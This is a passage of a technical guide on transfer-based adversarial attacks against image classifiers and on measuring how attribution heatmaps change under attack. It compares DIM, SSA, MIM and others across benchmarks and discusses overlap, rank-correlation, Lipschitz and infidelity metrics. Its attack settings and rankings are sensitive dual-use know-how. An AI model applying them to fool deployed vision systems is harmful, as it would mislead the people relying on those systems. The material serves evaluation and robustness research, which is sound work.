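The same transform can show which part of a perturbation changes a heatmap. The user applies the DCT to the perturbation, sets the high-frequency coefficients to zero and transforms back to get the low-frequency part. Subtracting this from the original perturbation gives the high-frequency part. The user rescales both parts to the same L2 length, adds each to the clean image separately, checks that the model's output has barely changed, and compares the heatmaps. If only the high-frequency part changes the heatmap, the explanation is sensitive mainly to fine speckle. The user also needs to recheck the L-infinity budget, because one part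 can exceed it even when the whole perturbation does not.

SSA's altered copies are less suitable for this comparison because they are far outside any usual budget. A factor of 0.5 on the constant pattern, for example, halves a channel's average brightness. The final SSA image stays within the budget. Long and colleagues show that SSA's perturbations move the highlighted region of a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based form of class activation mapping, away from the main object. But SSA is a prediction attack, so this doesn't show that Grad-CAM is unstable.

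NAA and MIG reverse the relationship between attack and attribution by using an attribution to decide what to change. They can therefore potentially test the attribution. If NAA's scores identify the neurons that matter, attacking those neurons should lower the truck logit more than attacking the same layer with the scores shuffled, at the same budget and number of steps. If the shuffled scores work just as well, the attribution provided no useful information about that layer for the attack.

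Using MIG to test the stability of an integrated gradients heatmap is risky because both can ignore the same pixels. Black pixels always score zero against a black reference, so MIG never changes them and their heatmap scores stay at zero. If the truck has black tyres, their scores may therefore look perfectly stable. PGD with random starts does not have this problem, and comparing its result with MIG's would show whether the choice of reference made the heatmap look more stable than it is.

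## Comparing how well the attacks transfer

The success rates that researchers publish for their own transfer attacks cannot be used to rank the attacks. Even MIM's success rates for transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 vary between papers, because the images and some of the settings differ.

Results for CDA, a trained generator like AdvGAN, differ far more between two benchmarks. Both tested it on ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the image. CDA fooled ViT-B on 82% of images in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), but on only 15% in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The benchmarks used different surrogates, but most of the gap probably comes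 from their budgets, which were 16/255 in the first and 8/255 in the second.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same surrogate, images, norm and budget for every attack, and several victims with different architectures. Researchers usually tested early transfer attacks at 16/255, but *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes a shift to 8/255 and even 4/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend 4/255 for untargeted attacks. They argue that a perturbation at 16/255 may spoil the image for every model, which doesn't show that the models share a weakness.

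The comparison should use only images that every model classifies correctly without an attack. In Zhao and colleagues' results, PGD has a success rate of 22.1% on an adversarially trained victim model. But that model misclassified 22.2% of the same images with no attack, so PGD did not increase its error rate.

The attacks should also be given equal computation. SSA usually takes 200 gradients per image, so a fair comparison would run DIM for ten steps with 20 resized copies at each step. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, treat the copies as members of an ensemble and argue for comparing attacks at the same ensemble size. Giving MIM 200 steps would be a poor way to equalise computation, because Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peaked within about ten steps and could then transfer worse.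 Most other iterative attacks needed around 50. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps. The user can choose the best number on a separate set of images, much as Li and colleagues tuned their settings on 500 images outside the test set.

Victim models should receive images in the same form as they would in use. Li and colleagues applied each victim's own resizing and cropping, which lowered BIM's average success from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang, Ge and colleagues, who maintain the TransferAttack collection, recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because attacks often produce fractional grey levels that these files cannot store. PNG is the safer format, since JPEG compression alters the picture further.

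The Carlini-Wagner attack has no epsilon, so Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, clipped its changes in L-infinity to compare it with FGSM and BIM.

Even then, small differences in success rate can be due to chance. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Zhao and colleagues could afford to test only 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, so the difference there between DIM's 65% and MIM's 61% is well within the margin of error. Attacks with equal budgets can also differ in how visibly they change an image. Under the same limit of 16 grey levels, the study's image-quality scores imply a root-mean-square change of about 15 levels for MIM but only 10 for PGD and DIM.

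### Does DIM hold up against its successors?

Zhao and colleagues compared DIM with four later attacks that also alter the input. They gave each attack five altered copies of the input per step and left out additions such as momentum. The table shows success rates after 50 steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. PGD is the baseline and uses no altered copies. Admix mixes a little of another image into each copy.

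| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |
| Darkened copies, as in SINIM | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Noisy copies, as in variance tuning | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| TIM | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| DIM | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |

DIM, the oldest of the five, does best on all four victim models. Differences in the number of copies had hidden this. In a test from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, noise with 20 copies beat DIM with one copy by 68.6% to 65.4%, but DIM with 20 copies reached 76.5%.

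Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's lead to its more varied copies. They measure variety by how much each transformation changes the model's top logit. Their explanation fits DIM and Admix, which are at the two extremes, but not the order of the methods in between. Darkening the copies produced more variety than adding noise, but transferred worse to every victim in the table.

That comparison left out SSA and SIA, but Wang, Ge and colleagues tested both, along with most of the other attacks in ABE. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. Their published averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools, so the averages in the table cover only the other undefended networks. DIM, TIM and SSA include momentum in these tests. DEM is a version of DIM that averages gradients over several resized copies of the image.

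| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| TIM | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| MIM | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| NAA | 52.8% | 31.2% |
| MIG | 61.6% | 38.5% |
| SINIM without the look-ahead | 62.2% | 38.3% |
| DIM | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| SSA | 86.1% | 67.8% |
| SIA | 90.0% | 74.2% |
| DEM | 91.1% | 65.3% |

DIM appears far weaker than SSA when it uses a single copy, but DEM, which uses several, beats SSA on convolutional networks and comes close on transformers. SIA still leads by nine points on transformers, though some of that lead may come from extra computation, since the paper does not report how many gradients each attack used. The same uncertainty applies to OPS, a 2025 attack that is the best input transformation in the collection, averaging 98.7% on the convolutional networks and 94.8% on the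 transformers. DIM therefore holds up well against its early successors, but the evidence does not show that it matches the newest ones.

TIM's ranking below MIM seems inconsistent with Zhao and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Wang, Ge and colleagues blur the gradient, as TIM's designers suggested, while Zhao and colleagues shift copies of the image. Li and colleagues also found that shifting the image works better than blurring the gradient. Blurring is still useful against defences, its original purpose. Against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, TIM succeeded 32% of the time and MIM 13%.

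### Gains that disappear against a stronger baseline

TA-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, comes closest to the fair protocol. They used 5,000 images that all the victims classified correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, and they used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate. They report the victims' accuracy, which converts directly into a success rate because the victims classified every clean image correctly.

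BIM succeeded only 8.4% of the time on average. The best combination of simple additions that Li and colleagues found succeeded 57.6% of the time. It used noise, randomly dropped patches of the perturbation, DIM, TIM and a variant of MIM's momentum. It altered only one copy of the image per step, so it needed no more gradients than BIM. Switching between three forms of momentum, including MIM's and SINIM's, changed the result by less than 0.1 points. Adding SINIM's darkening made the combination slightly worse, perhaps because so many alterations at once left the image too unlike a normal photograph.

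More elaborate attacks have more difficulty improving on the strong combination than on BIM. Added to BIM, NAA raised average success from 8.4% to 27.4%, the best result among the attacks that change the loss or the gradient calculation and work on all ten surrogates. Added to the combination, NAA succeeded 57.4% of the time, no better than the combination alone. Variance tuning and two other attacks that average many gradients did worse than simple baselines that used the same kind of alterations and the same number of gradients. Li and colleagues conclude that the averaging may account for most of these attacks' gains.

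NAA's results also depend heavily on implementation. It beat DIM by 18 points on ViT-B in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but trailed DIM by eight points on a vision transformer in the TransferAttack results. In the latter, NAA fooled even its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images. A poorly chosen layer may explain the weaker results, since Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of layer strongly affects such attacks.

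The surrogate can matter more than the attack. In TA-Bench, switching from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one raised BIM's success rate from 12.2% to 52.5%. With the strong combination, though, the ordinary network did better, at 64.3% against 57.0%. This qualifies Jiang and Chen's finding that the adversarially trained surrogate did better with or without resizing. *TransferBench* criticises tests of multi-surrogate attacks for ignoring the choice of surrogates and leaving out robust victims. *Defense That Attacks* reports on 36 networks trained to study how adversarial training affects transfer. It argues that robustness reports should also cover how readily a model's adversarial examples fool other models.

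### Convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models

Perturbations transfer less well between the two kinds of network than within one kind. Li and colleagues added SGM to their strong combination and tested it with two surrogates. SGM takes more of the gradient from a network's skip connections. The averages below exclude the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Success on convolutional networks | Success on vision transformers |
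|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 55% |
| ViT-B | 67% | 77% |

Li and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. Their figures support this: the success rate drops 10 points when attacks built on ViT-B are moved to convolutional networks, and 28 points when attacks built on ResNet-50 are moved to transformers. But part of ResNet-50's success against other convolutional networks comes from the older models in the test. Its attacks fooled VGG-19 on 97% of images, but the newer ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 on only about 71%. Testing only on older convolutional networks would make ResNet-50 look like a much better surrogate than it is.

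The evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, is narrower. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues changed only the encoder. Perturbations from plain PGD transferred between adversarially trained encoders, but only weakly to them from an ordinary CLIP encoder. This experiment isolates the encoder's role well, but it is weaker evidence about transfer between two products, which would normally have different language models too.

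### Testing a second model's explanations

Transfer gives a way to test explanations with a perturbation that owes nothing to the gradients of the model being explained. Suppose the surrogate is ResNet-50, the model under study is ViT-B, and both correctly classify the same 1,000 images. The test could run as follows:

1. Run DIM on ResNet-50 at 4/255 to get a perturbation for each image. As a control, make a second version of each image using the perturbation computed for a different image. The control has about the same size and texture but was not designed for that picture.
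2. Save all the images and pass them to ViT-B with its usual preprocessing.
3. Keep an image only if ViT-B gives the clean, attacked and control versions the same class, and if that class's logit changes by less than a margin chosen in advance, say 5%.
4. Compute ViT-B's attribution for that logit on all three versions.
5. Measure how far the attacked and control heatmaps each differ from the clean one, and count the images on which the attack caused the larger change.

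If 400 images remain and the attack disturbs the heatmaps no more than the control does, the count should be near 200 and would rarely exceed 220 by chance. A count of 260 would be strong evidence that the attack disturbs the heatmaps more than an equally large change of the same texture.

The benchmarks' rankings are a poor guide to which attack to use here, because the test discards more images when an attack succeeds more often. ViT-B was also most robust on the images that remain, so the user should report how many the filter removed. To compare two attacks, the user should keep only the images that pass the filter under both.

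The three large benchmarks do not include this experiment. They score attacks by the victim models' predictions, and Zhao and colleagues also measure visibility. The TransferAttack collection contains an attack that deliberately changes the surrogate's Grad-CAM heatmap, but Wang, Ge and colleagues score it on predictions too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues come closer by mapping what different defences are sensitive to, but they use the maps to compare the defences, not to test whether one model's attribution survives a perturbation.

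A large effect would show that a perturbation computed on another model can change ViT-B's heatmaps while barely changing the explained output. It would not show that the two models rely on the same image features, because even a surrogate that classifies poorly can produce perturbations that transfer well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one surrogate modified to improve transfer classified only 34.9% of the clean images correctly, yet its perturbations fooled DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time.

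A null result is harder to interpret. The heatmaps may be stable, the perturbation may have missed the features ViT-B uses, or the filter may have removed the images on which it affected them. Raising the budget helps separate these cases. If the attack then fools ViT-B much more often than the control does, the perturbations carry over, and stable heatmaps at 4/255 are stronger evidence of robustness. The user can also run DIM directly on ViT-B at 4/255 and repeat the comparison. If the heatmaps change only under the direct attack, the null result reflects weak transfer. Even if neither attack changes them, an attack that targets the heatmap itself still might.

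## Measuring how much an explanation changes under attack

The measured difference between the heatmaps of a clean and an attacked input depends heavily on the measure used. Some measures barely change when a heatmap moves to different parts of an object, while others drop sharply when it shifts by a pixel or two.

### Setting up the comparison

The user can follow the procedure from the ViT-B test, but run the attack directly on the model under study. Only the image changes, while the explained output (such as the truck logit), the reference input and any random seed stay fixed. For the control, the user gives each component of the attack's perturbation a random sign. The user puts images that change class in a separate group instead of discarding them, and records how far the explained logit moved on every image. Within each group, the user measures how far the attacked and control heatmaps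 each differ from the clean one.

Before clipping, the random-sign control has the same L-infinity and L2 norms as the attack. Gaussian noise can match only one of these norms at a time.

Comparing two attacks also requires perturbations of the same actual size, not just the same budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) ran FGSM and PGD on cybersecurity classifiers with budgets of up to 0.30. By default, its PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, while FGSM moved it by the full 0.30 at the largest budget.

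Some attribution methods are random. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of noisy copies of the image, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. For these methods, the user should also explain the clean image with a second random seed, to see how much the heatmap changes without an adversarial perturbation.

### When the prediction changes too

Heatmaps that explain different predicted classes need not match. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows a handwritten 9 that a network reads as a 4 after an attack. In the new heatmap, the top of the digit has negative scores, which is reasonable for an explanation of "4" because a handwritten 4 is often open at the top.

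Explaining the same class throughout removes this problem, but the output for that class can still change. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, derive the integrated gradients scores for a one-layer model F(x) = H(w·x), where H is any smooth function:

$$A(x) = \big[F(x)-F(x')\big]\;\frac{(x-x')\odot w}{(x-x')\cdot w}$$

Each feature's score is the total to explain multiplied by that feature's share of it. With weights (2, 1), input (1, 1) and a reference of zero, the shares are two thirds and one third. If an attack darkens both features equally and lowers the total from 0.9 to 0.6, the scores fall from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2). The distance between the two sets of scores is above zero under any metric, although the features' order and shares have not changed.

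Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the change in the scores is proportional to the change in the output, but this isn't exactly true even for one layer. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.8) leaves the output unchanged but raises the first feature's share from 67% to 73%. In a deep network, the shares can change much more while the output stays the same. A test of explanations should measure this kind of change.

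Averaging over all the images can hide the difference between those whose predicted class changes and those whose class holds. Suppose the clean and attacked heatmaps agree on 80% of their top pixels when the class holds and on 30% when it changes. An attack that changes the class of 10 images in 100 gives an average of 75%, while one that changes 40 gives 60%. The second attack looks more damaging to the explanations only because it changes the class of more images, since agreement within each group is the same for both attacks.

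*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) tests stability with counterfactuals, realistic variations of an input that usually receive a different prediction. It computes SHAP scores for the model's logit and uses only the nearest counterfactuals to control for distance. But SHAP scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the difference between the logit and a baseline, so some scores have to change if the logit crosses the decision boundary.

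Another approach is to perturb only unimportant features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition of stability based on a similar idea. In Captum, the user could give FGSM a mask covering only the lowest-scored pixels. The weakness is that these pixels are chosen using the attribution under test, so the user should also check that the model's output barely changes.

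### Overlap, rank correlation and structural similarity

Top-k overlap compares only the highest-scored features. If S is the set of the k highest-scored features in the clean heatmap and T is the same set for the attacked one, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S\cap T|}{k}$$

Spearman correlation compares the whole ranking. With n features and no ties, and with d_i as the change in feature i's rank,

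$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and −1 means it is reversed. The example below shows two heatmaps that an attack could produce for an input with ten features. Each contains the same ten scores as the clean heatmap in a different order, so all three heatmaps sum to 1.63, as completeness requires if the output has not changed.

| Feature | Clean | Attacked, heatmap A | Attacked, heatmap B |
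|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| **Top-3 overlap** | | 1 | 0 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| **L2 distance from clean** | | 0.11 | 0.96 |

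Spearman correlation can fall further after a harmless change to a heatmap than after a serious one. For ten features, the correlation is 1 − 6S/990, where S is the sum of the squared rank changes. In heatmap A, only the unimportant features change places, but S is 112 and the correlation is 0.32. In heatmap B, the three most important features swap ranks with three that hardly mattered. Each of the six moves by three ranks, so S is only 54 and the correlation is 0.67. This can also happen in images, where thousands of background pixels with scores near zero can dominate the ranking.

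Top-3 overlap is the more sensible measure here, but it can also mislead. If the six highest scores had been 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.45, the exchange in heatmap B would have changed each score by only 0.03, but the overlap would still be zero. Reporting the L2 distance as well distinguishes the two cases. The user must also decide whether to rank scores by their signed or absolute values, because a feature that changes from strongly positive to strongly negative keeps its place in an absolute ranking.

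Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from image processing. It compares two heatmaps a and b in small windows, using each window's means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and give a score of 1 to any window that is blank in both heatmaps. If 90% of the windows are blank in both heatmaps and the rest score zero, the average is still 0.9. SSIM can therefore look high for sparse heatmaps that have nothing in common, so it is best compared with the value for two unrelated images.

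### Relating the change to the size of the perturbation

Write Φ(x) for the full list of scores at x. The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed for explanations, is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

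The search for the worst x′ used up to 200 evaluations of the explanation, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For one ImageNet photograph, it found a nearly identical image with a very different saliency map. The model still predicted "bull mastiff", with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308. The search is itself a simple explanation attack, because it maximises the change in the heatmap. Overall, methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient-based ones.

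Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of the estimate is ideal and use it to compare methods. For saliency maps, the estimate can also depend on how close the input is to a point where the model's slope changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the output of a network with ReLU units, a common type, is piecewise linear, while its attribution is piecewise constant. Suppose a model with one feature has a slope of 1 up to 0.5 and a slope of 3 above it. An input of 0.49 is 0.01 from the point where the saliency score jumps from 1 to 3, so the estimate is 2/0.01 = 200. At 0.499 it is 2,000. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero avoids the jump because its score is the change in output from the reference, so its estimate never exceeds 3.

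Max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|$$

In the one-feature model, it is 2 for both inputs at any radius above 0.01. Max-sensitivity is at most r times the largest ratio within radius r. Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by sampling random points, which gives only a lower bound. In an image with thousands of pixel values, random points may miss the directions that change the heatmap most, so the sample should also include attacked images.

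Both measures depend on the scale of the scores. An attribution method whose scores are twice as large has twice the sensitivity, even if the pattern is the same. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore uses percentage changes. Its relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\;\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

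where the inner divisions are feature by feature and ε_min prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. Relative representation stability divides instead by the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer, and relative output stability divides by the change in the logits. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which applies the measures to models that recognise human activities, considers only neighbours with the same prediction.

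Relative output stability comes closest to accounting for a changed output, because a given heatmap change counts for more when the logits barely moved. But it measures heatmap changes as percentages, which exaggerate changes in tiny scores. In the ten-feature example, the percentage changes have an L2 norm of 6.5 for heatmap A and 11.5 for heatmap B, although the plain distances differ by a factor of nine. Most of A's norm comes from feature 10, whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.07. Scores of exactly zero, which black pixels always have against a black reference, need separate treatment.

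Two libraries automate many of these calculations. Quantus evaluates explanations of neural networks, and OpenXAI is a benchmark for explanations of models trained on tabular data.

| Measure | Quantus | OpenXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Compares a heatmap with an object mask | Compares scores with a model's known coefficients |
| Spearman correlation | Available as a similarity function | Compares scores with a model's known coefficients |
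| SSIM | Available as a similarity function | No |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Yes | No |
| Max-sensitivity | Yes | No |
| Relative stability | All three versions | All three versions |

The top-k overlap measures in both libraries compare an explanation with a known answer, so they measure its quality rather than its stability. To compare clean and attacked heatmaps, the user has to compute the overlap separately, which takes a few lines of code. The libraries' stability measures use random perturbations by default, so they show how an explanation behaves under attack only if the user replaces these with adversarial ones. Captum also has functions for max-sensitivity and for infidelity, a measure of faithfulness.

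### Accuracy falls, the measures barely move

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, attacked 189 ImageNet photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under FGSM and 45.50% under BIM, but their measures of explanation quality hardly changed. They compared the 15% of pixels with the highest attribution scores with a mask of the object, using intersection over union (the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either). For Grad-CAM, the intersection over union fell from 34.7% to 33.7% under FGSM and 32.8% under BIM. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it changed by less than half a percentage point.

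This is weak evidence that the explanations were stable, because Nur and Sadat compared each heatmap with the object rather than with the clean heatmap. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and the clean heatmap highlights 30 of them. If the attack moves the highlights to 30 other pixels of the object, both heatmaps have an intersection over union of 30% with the object, but the top-30 overlap between them is zero. Nur and Sadat also averaged over images whose predictions held and images whose predictions changed, and they had no noise control. They rightly conclude that these measures may be too insensitive to detect an attack.

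### Accuracy holds, the attributions drift

Rajhans and Khawarev found the opposite pattern in XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, XGBoost was 98.1% accurate on clean inputs. Under an attack called ZOO, its accuracy averaged 98.0% across all budgets, but its SHAP scores drifted.

ZOO has no access to gradients, so it estimates them by changing one feature at a time slightly and comparing the losses. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so most of these estimates are zero and the attack moves almost at random. Square Attack, which does not need gradients, brought the same average down to 36.2%. Most of the ZOO result therefore reflects how the attributions respond to noise rather than to a successful attack.

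The size of the drift is also unclear. Rajhans and Khawarev summarise it in an Explainability Stability Index, where D(ε) is the average change in the SHAP scores at budget ε:

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1-\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\frac{D(\epsilon)}{D(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon$$

The index divides by the drift at the largest budget, so multiplying all the drift by ten would leave it unchanged. It is 0.5 if the drift grows in a straight line and near zero if the drift reaches its final level almost at once. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.111 under ZOO and 0.117 under Square Attack, so the drift levelled off early under both attacks. These scores don't show which attack caused more drift. On a dataset of encrypted network traffic, XGBoost scored 0.056 under ZOO. With ten evenly spaced budgets and the trapezoidal rule, the index takes this value when the drift is already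 at its maximum at the smallest nonzero budget.

The index also makes comparisons between models difficult. Random forests scored higher than XGBoost on all four datasets under ZOO. Under Square Attack, the order reversed on the encrypted traffic, where XGBoost's scores drifted by 0.063 to 0.101 per feature and the random forest's by 0.008 to 0.010. These figures are not directly comparable, because the scores are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest.

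Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still distort its explanation. This is plausible, but the attack may have changed XGBoost's log-odds substantially without crossing the decision boundary, in which case the SHAP scores had to change too. Reporting the change in log-odds for each input would show how much of the change in SHAP scores was justified.

### Allowing for shifts of a few pixels

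Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that top-k overlap makes heatmaps look more fragile than they are. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the right, the overlap can fall to zero even though a person would see the same heatmap. They also found that random perturbations can reduce top-k overlap as much as established explanation attacks do, which is a good reason to include a noise control.

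Their alternative counts a pixel as a match if it lies near a highlighted pixel in the other heatmap. Let N_w(T) be all the pixels within w rows and w columns of a pixel in T. The two versions of the measure are

$$\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}$$

When w is zero, both versions of the measure equal the ordinary overlap. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small images, an explanation attack reduced the ordinary overlap of integrated gradients heatmaps to about 40%. Allowing a shift of one pixel raised one version of the measure to over 90%, so most of the highlights had barely moved.

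Too large a tolerance makes unrelated heatmaps look similar. With w at 3, each highlighted pixel covers a 7-by-7 square. If 1,000 highlighted pixels are scattered at random over a 224-by-224 image, their squares cover about 62% of it. Two unrelated heatmaps would then score about 62%, compared with an ordinary overlap of 2%. Real heatmaps are more clustered, so the chance level is usually lower, but the user should measure it by comparing heatmaps from different images.

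Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and 70% of the responses agreed with the tolerant measure. However, the survey's design favoured that measure. They counted three answers as agreement with it, including that the heatmaps looked different but both related to the image. Only a preference for the clean heatmap counted as agreement with ordinary overlap.

By the same measures, networks adversarially trained on PGD examples had more stable integrated gradients heatmaps than ordinary networks on smaller datasets, but the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were mixed. The table shows the agreement between heatmaps before and after a random-sign perturbation. DeepLIFT scores features by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

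| Attribution method | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, PGD training | Within 3 pixels, ordinary training | Within 3 pixels, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

Kamath and colleagues summarise this by saying that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets, but it reverses for saliency maps and remains large for DeepLIFT. Because the perturbation is random noise, the table does not show whether PGD training protects ImageNet heatmaps from a deliberate attack.

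### Stability and faithfulness

A program that returned the same heatmap for every image would pass all of these stability tests. Yeh and colleagues note that such a constant explanation is the optimum for sensitivity, and therefore pair sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness called infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

I is a random change subtracted from the input. The scores predict how much this will lower the output, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction.

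Suppose a linear model outputs 3x₁ + x₂. Its saliency map is (3, 1) for every input, so its sensitivity is zero. An explanation that always returns (1, 1) also has a sensitivity of zero. If the perturbation I lowers one of the two features by 1, chosen at random, the output falls by 3 or by 1. The saliency map predicts both changes correctly, so its infidelity is zero. The (1, 1) explanation predicts a fall of 1 each time, so its infidelity is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Infidelity therefore distinguishes the correct constant heatmap from the useless one when sensitivity cannot. Insertion and deletion scores, which ABE reports, are another check on faithfulness.

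Infidelity also helps to interpret a change in a heatmap. In the one-feature model, the saliency score is 1 at an input of 0.49 and 3 at 0.51. Both scores predict the effect of a change of 0.005 exactly, so the jump between them reflects a real change in the model's local behaviour. If the whole feature is removed, the score at 0.49 is still exact, but the score at 0.51 predicts a fall of 1.53 when the output falls by only 0.53. It is therefore useful to compute infidelity at both the clean and attacked inputs, with changes of the size that the explanation is meant to describe. If infidelity rises after the attack, the explanation has become worse, but if it stays low, the heatmap probably changed because the model's behaviour did.

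Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing, such as SmoothGrad's, can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful, lowering its sensitivity and its infidelity. Heavy smoothing eventually moves the heatmap toward a constant one, so measuring infidelity helps in deciding how much to smooth.

The model may also cause an unstable heatmap. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, show that models whose outputs vary smoothly near an input tend to have stable explanations there. The model is a likely cause if several attribution methods produce heatmaps that change on the same image, but if only one does, the method is the first thing to check.

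How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image but not for its neighbour. A heatmap that changes between the two images is then useful for debugging. Someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself.

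## Attacking the explanation while the prediction stays the same

A heatmap that stays stable under FGSM or PGD may still change completely under an explanation attack, which searches for a nearby input with the same output but a different attribution.

### Why prediction attacks miss the worst case

Suppose a model has two features and outputs a smooth version of the larger one:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(e^{\beta x_1}+e^{\beta x_2}\big)$$

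With β at 100, the saliency map at (1.01, 1.00) is (0.73, 0.27), so the first feature ranks higher. The table compares two attacks that may change each feature by at most 0.01.

| Attack | Input | Output | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.01, 1.00) | 1.0131 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| FGSM, lowering the output | (1.00, 0.99) | 1.0031 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| Explanation attack | (1.00, 1.01) | 1.0131 | (0.27, 0.73) |

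FGSM lowers the output as far as the budget allows, but the saliency map stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the features. The explanation attack swaps the two values, which reverses the ranking and leaves the output unchanged.

In general, a small change δ moves the output by about g·δ and the saliency map by about Hδ, where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a step of fixed length, the output changes most along g, and the map along the leading eigenvector of H. In the example, that eigenvector is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to FGSM's direction.

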